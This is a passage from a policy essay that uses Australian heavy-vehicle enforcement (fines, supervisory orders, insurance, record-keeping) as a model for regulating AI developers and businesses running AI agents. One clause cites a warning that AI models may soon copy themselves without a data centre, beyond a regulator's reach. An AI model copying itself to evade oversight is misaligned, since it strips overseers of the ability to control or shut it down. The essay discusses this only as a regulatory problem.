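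A court could also take away what the company gained. In March 2026 a court fined two related crane companies A$174,000 for failing to enrol their cranes in a required tracking programme. It also ordered one of them to pay A$15,000 under a "commercial benefits penalty order", according to NHVR. For a developer that skipped tests and released a model six weeks early, the gain might be six weeks of extra sales. Lawyers would argue about how many of those customers would have bought the model later anyway, but the purpose of the penalty would be easy to understand.

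### Executives and court supervision

Fines on a company do less to deter its executives, since shareholders bear most of the cost. The HVNL addresses this by placing a duty on executives personally. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, which is a serious threat whatever an executive earns. But directors in the cases described earlier were often fined between A$7,000 and A$42,000, which the head of a leading AI company would barely notice.

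Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. A developer might give the title of chief safety officer to somebody who has no power to delay a release, then blame that person when something goes wrong. So investigators should start with the people who set the release date, whatever their titles. Even so, some capable people may refuse senior safety jobs if they fear prosecution for other executives' decisions.

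A supervisory intervention order can cost much more than the fine that goes with it. In April 2026 a company in Fairfield, New South Wales, pleaded guilty to overloading a truck and agreed to a 12-month order. It had to put a certified weighbridge at every depot it owned, install scales on trucks and train its staff, at an estimated cost of A$636,000. That was 72 times its A$8,800 fine, which the court suspended. A court could order an AI developer to build a properly isolated test environment, pay an outside tester and send the regulator a monthly list of incidents.

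These orders can also produce evidence. After a fatigue conviction in 2023, a driver had to send NHVR pages from his work diary. The pages revealed 11 more offences, and he was back in court in 2025, facing fines of A$45,000. But a company under an order from March 2023 did not train its staff or make sure its drivers used electronic diaries, despite NHVR's repeated attempts to help. Nearly two years later, a court fined it A$20,000.

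For a large developer, a supervisory order would probably do more good than a fixed fine or a charge against one executive, because it would change how the company tests its models. The fine for disobeying the order would have to be much larger than A$20,000. A law could base that fine on the company's turnover and allow the court to stop the model's use if the company still refused to comply.

### Foreign, anonymous and insolvent parties

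Courts often convict trucking companies that don't turn up to hearings. An Australian court might also convict a foreign AI developer in its absence, but it could not easily collect the fine or make staff overseas hand over records. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and Australia's planned law for automated vehicles would require a local presence. An AI law could include a similar requirement and bar local businesses from buying models from a developer that ignored it.

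That sanction would also hurt local customers. A developer might also leave a market of Australia's size rather than comply, especially if Australia's rules differed from everyone else's. The regulator would do better to accept test results from trusted foreign regulators and save a ban for developers that refuse to answer questions about a serious danger.

An anonymous modifier is harder to deal with because the regulator may have nobody to send a notice to. Blycha and colleagues' register would let a business refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as a weighbridge operator could refuse a truck without plates. It would not stop someone who never intended to register, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. Such people still need computing power and usually somewhere to publish the model, so a regulator could ask compute providers and hosting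 websites to identify or remove them. This may become less effective if AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre, which Blycha and colleagues warn may soon be possible.

Insolvent companies are easy to identify but may be unable to pay. In September 2022 NHVR officers found a company's truck almost half a metre too wide, and NHVR later accepted an enforceable undertaking instead of continuing to prosecute. The company was in administration, a form of insolvency, for part of the undertaking's term and did not do everything it had promised. In September 2025 a court fined it A$12,000.

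The invented broker has the same weakness. It is already A$1 million short, and a large fine could leave even less for the hauliers. The law could require any business whose agent handles other people's money to carry insurance or set some money aside. Insurers might then insist on phone calls and spending limits, although they would need reliable records to set a fair price. Under strict liability, a business would be responsible even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues argue that this would discourage businesses from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

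Insolvency can also destroy evidence. A company that stops paying its cloud bills may lose its files, including the agent's logs. The compute provider could reasonably keep the files for 90 days and tell the regulator before deleting them. This would cost little and wouldn't require the provider to read them.

### Existing powers and missing expertise

Some regulators can already demand records from AI companies. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands,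 according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which is well suited to a company that overstated its safeguards. It is less suited to a company that promised nothing and tested nothing, although the FTC could argue that such conduct was unfair. Australia's companies and financial markets regulator has used financial services law similarly. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the Federal Court held that a firm had broken that law by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. An insurer might face a similar case over its claims agent, but a freight broker without a financial services licence would not.

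A regulator also needs people who can understand the records it receives. NHVR grew from 180 staff in 2013–14 to 1,060 in 2024–25, according to its annual report. Some of that growth came from taking over roadside work from the states. No government has a comparable body of AI inspectors to transfer. New inspectors would probably be hard to recruit, because anyone who can find a hidden fault in a model can earn a great deal at the company that trained it.

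Outside testers could fill some of the gap, but many depend on AI developers for work or for access to models. The regulator would therefore need to choose the tester itself, have the developer pay, and occasionally repeat a test to check the result. NHVR has a similar task with the private auditors who assess trucking operators. In 2024–25 it was still working on their compliance and capability before the new accreditation rules began.

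Some investigations don't require a machine learning expert. In the invented case, a fraud investigator could compare the bank records with the agent's log, and could see without technical training that the broker had raised the limit and left nobody on duty. The regulator would need specialists mainly to examine the fine-tuning and the developer's test results. It could therefore start with agents that handle other people's money, hire investigators from banks and police forces, and borrow technical staff from a public AI safety institute when a case depended on the model itself.
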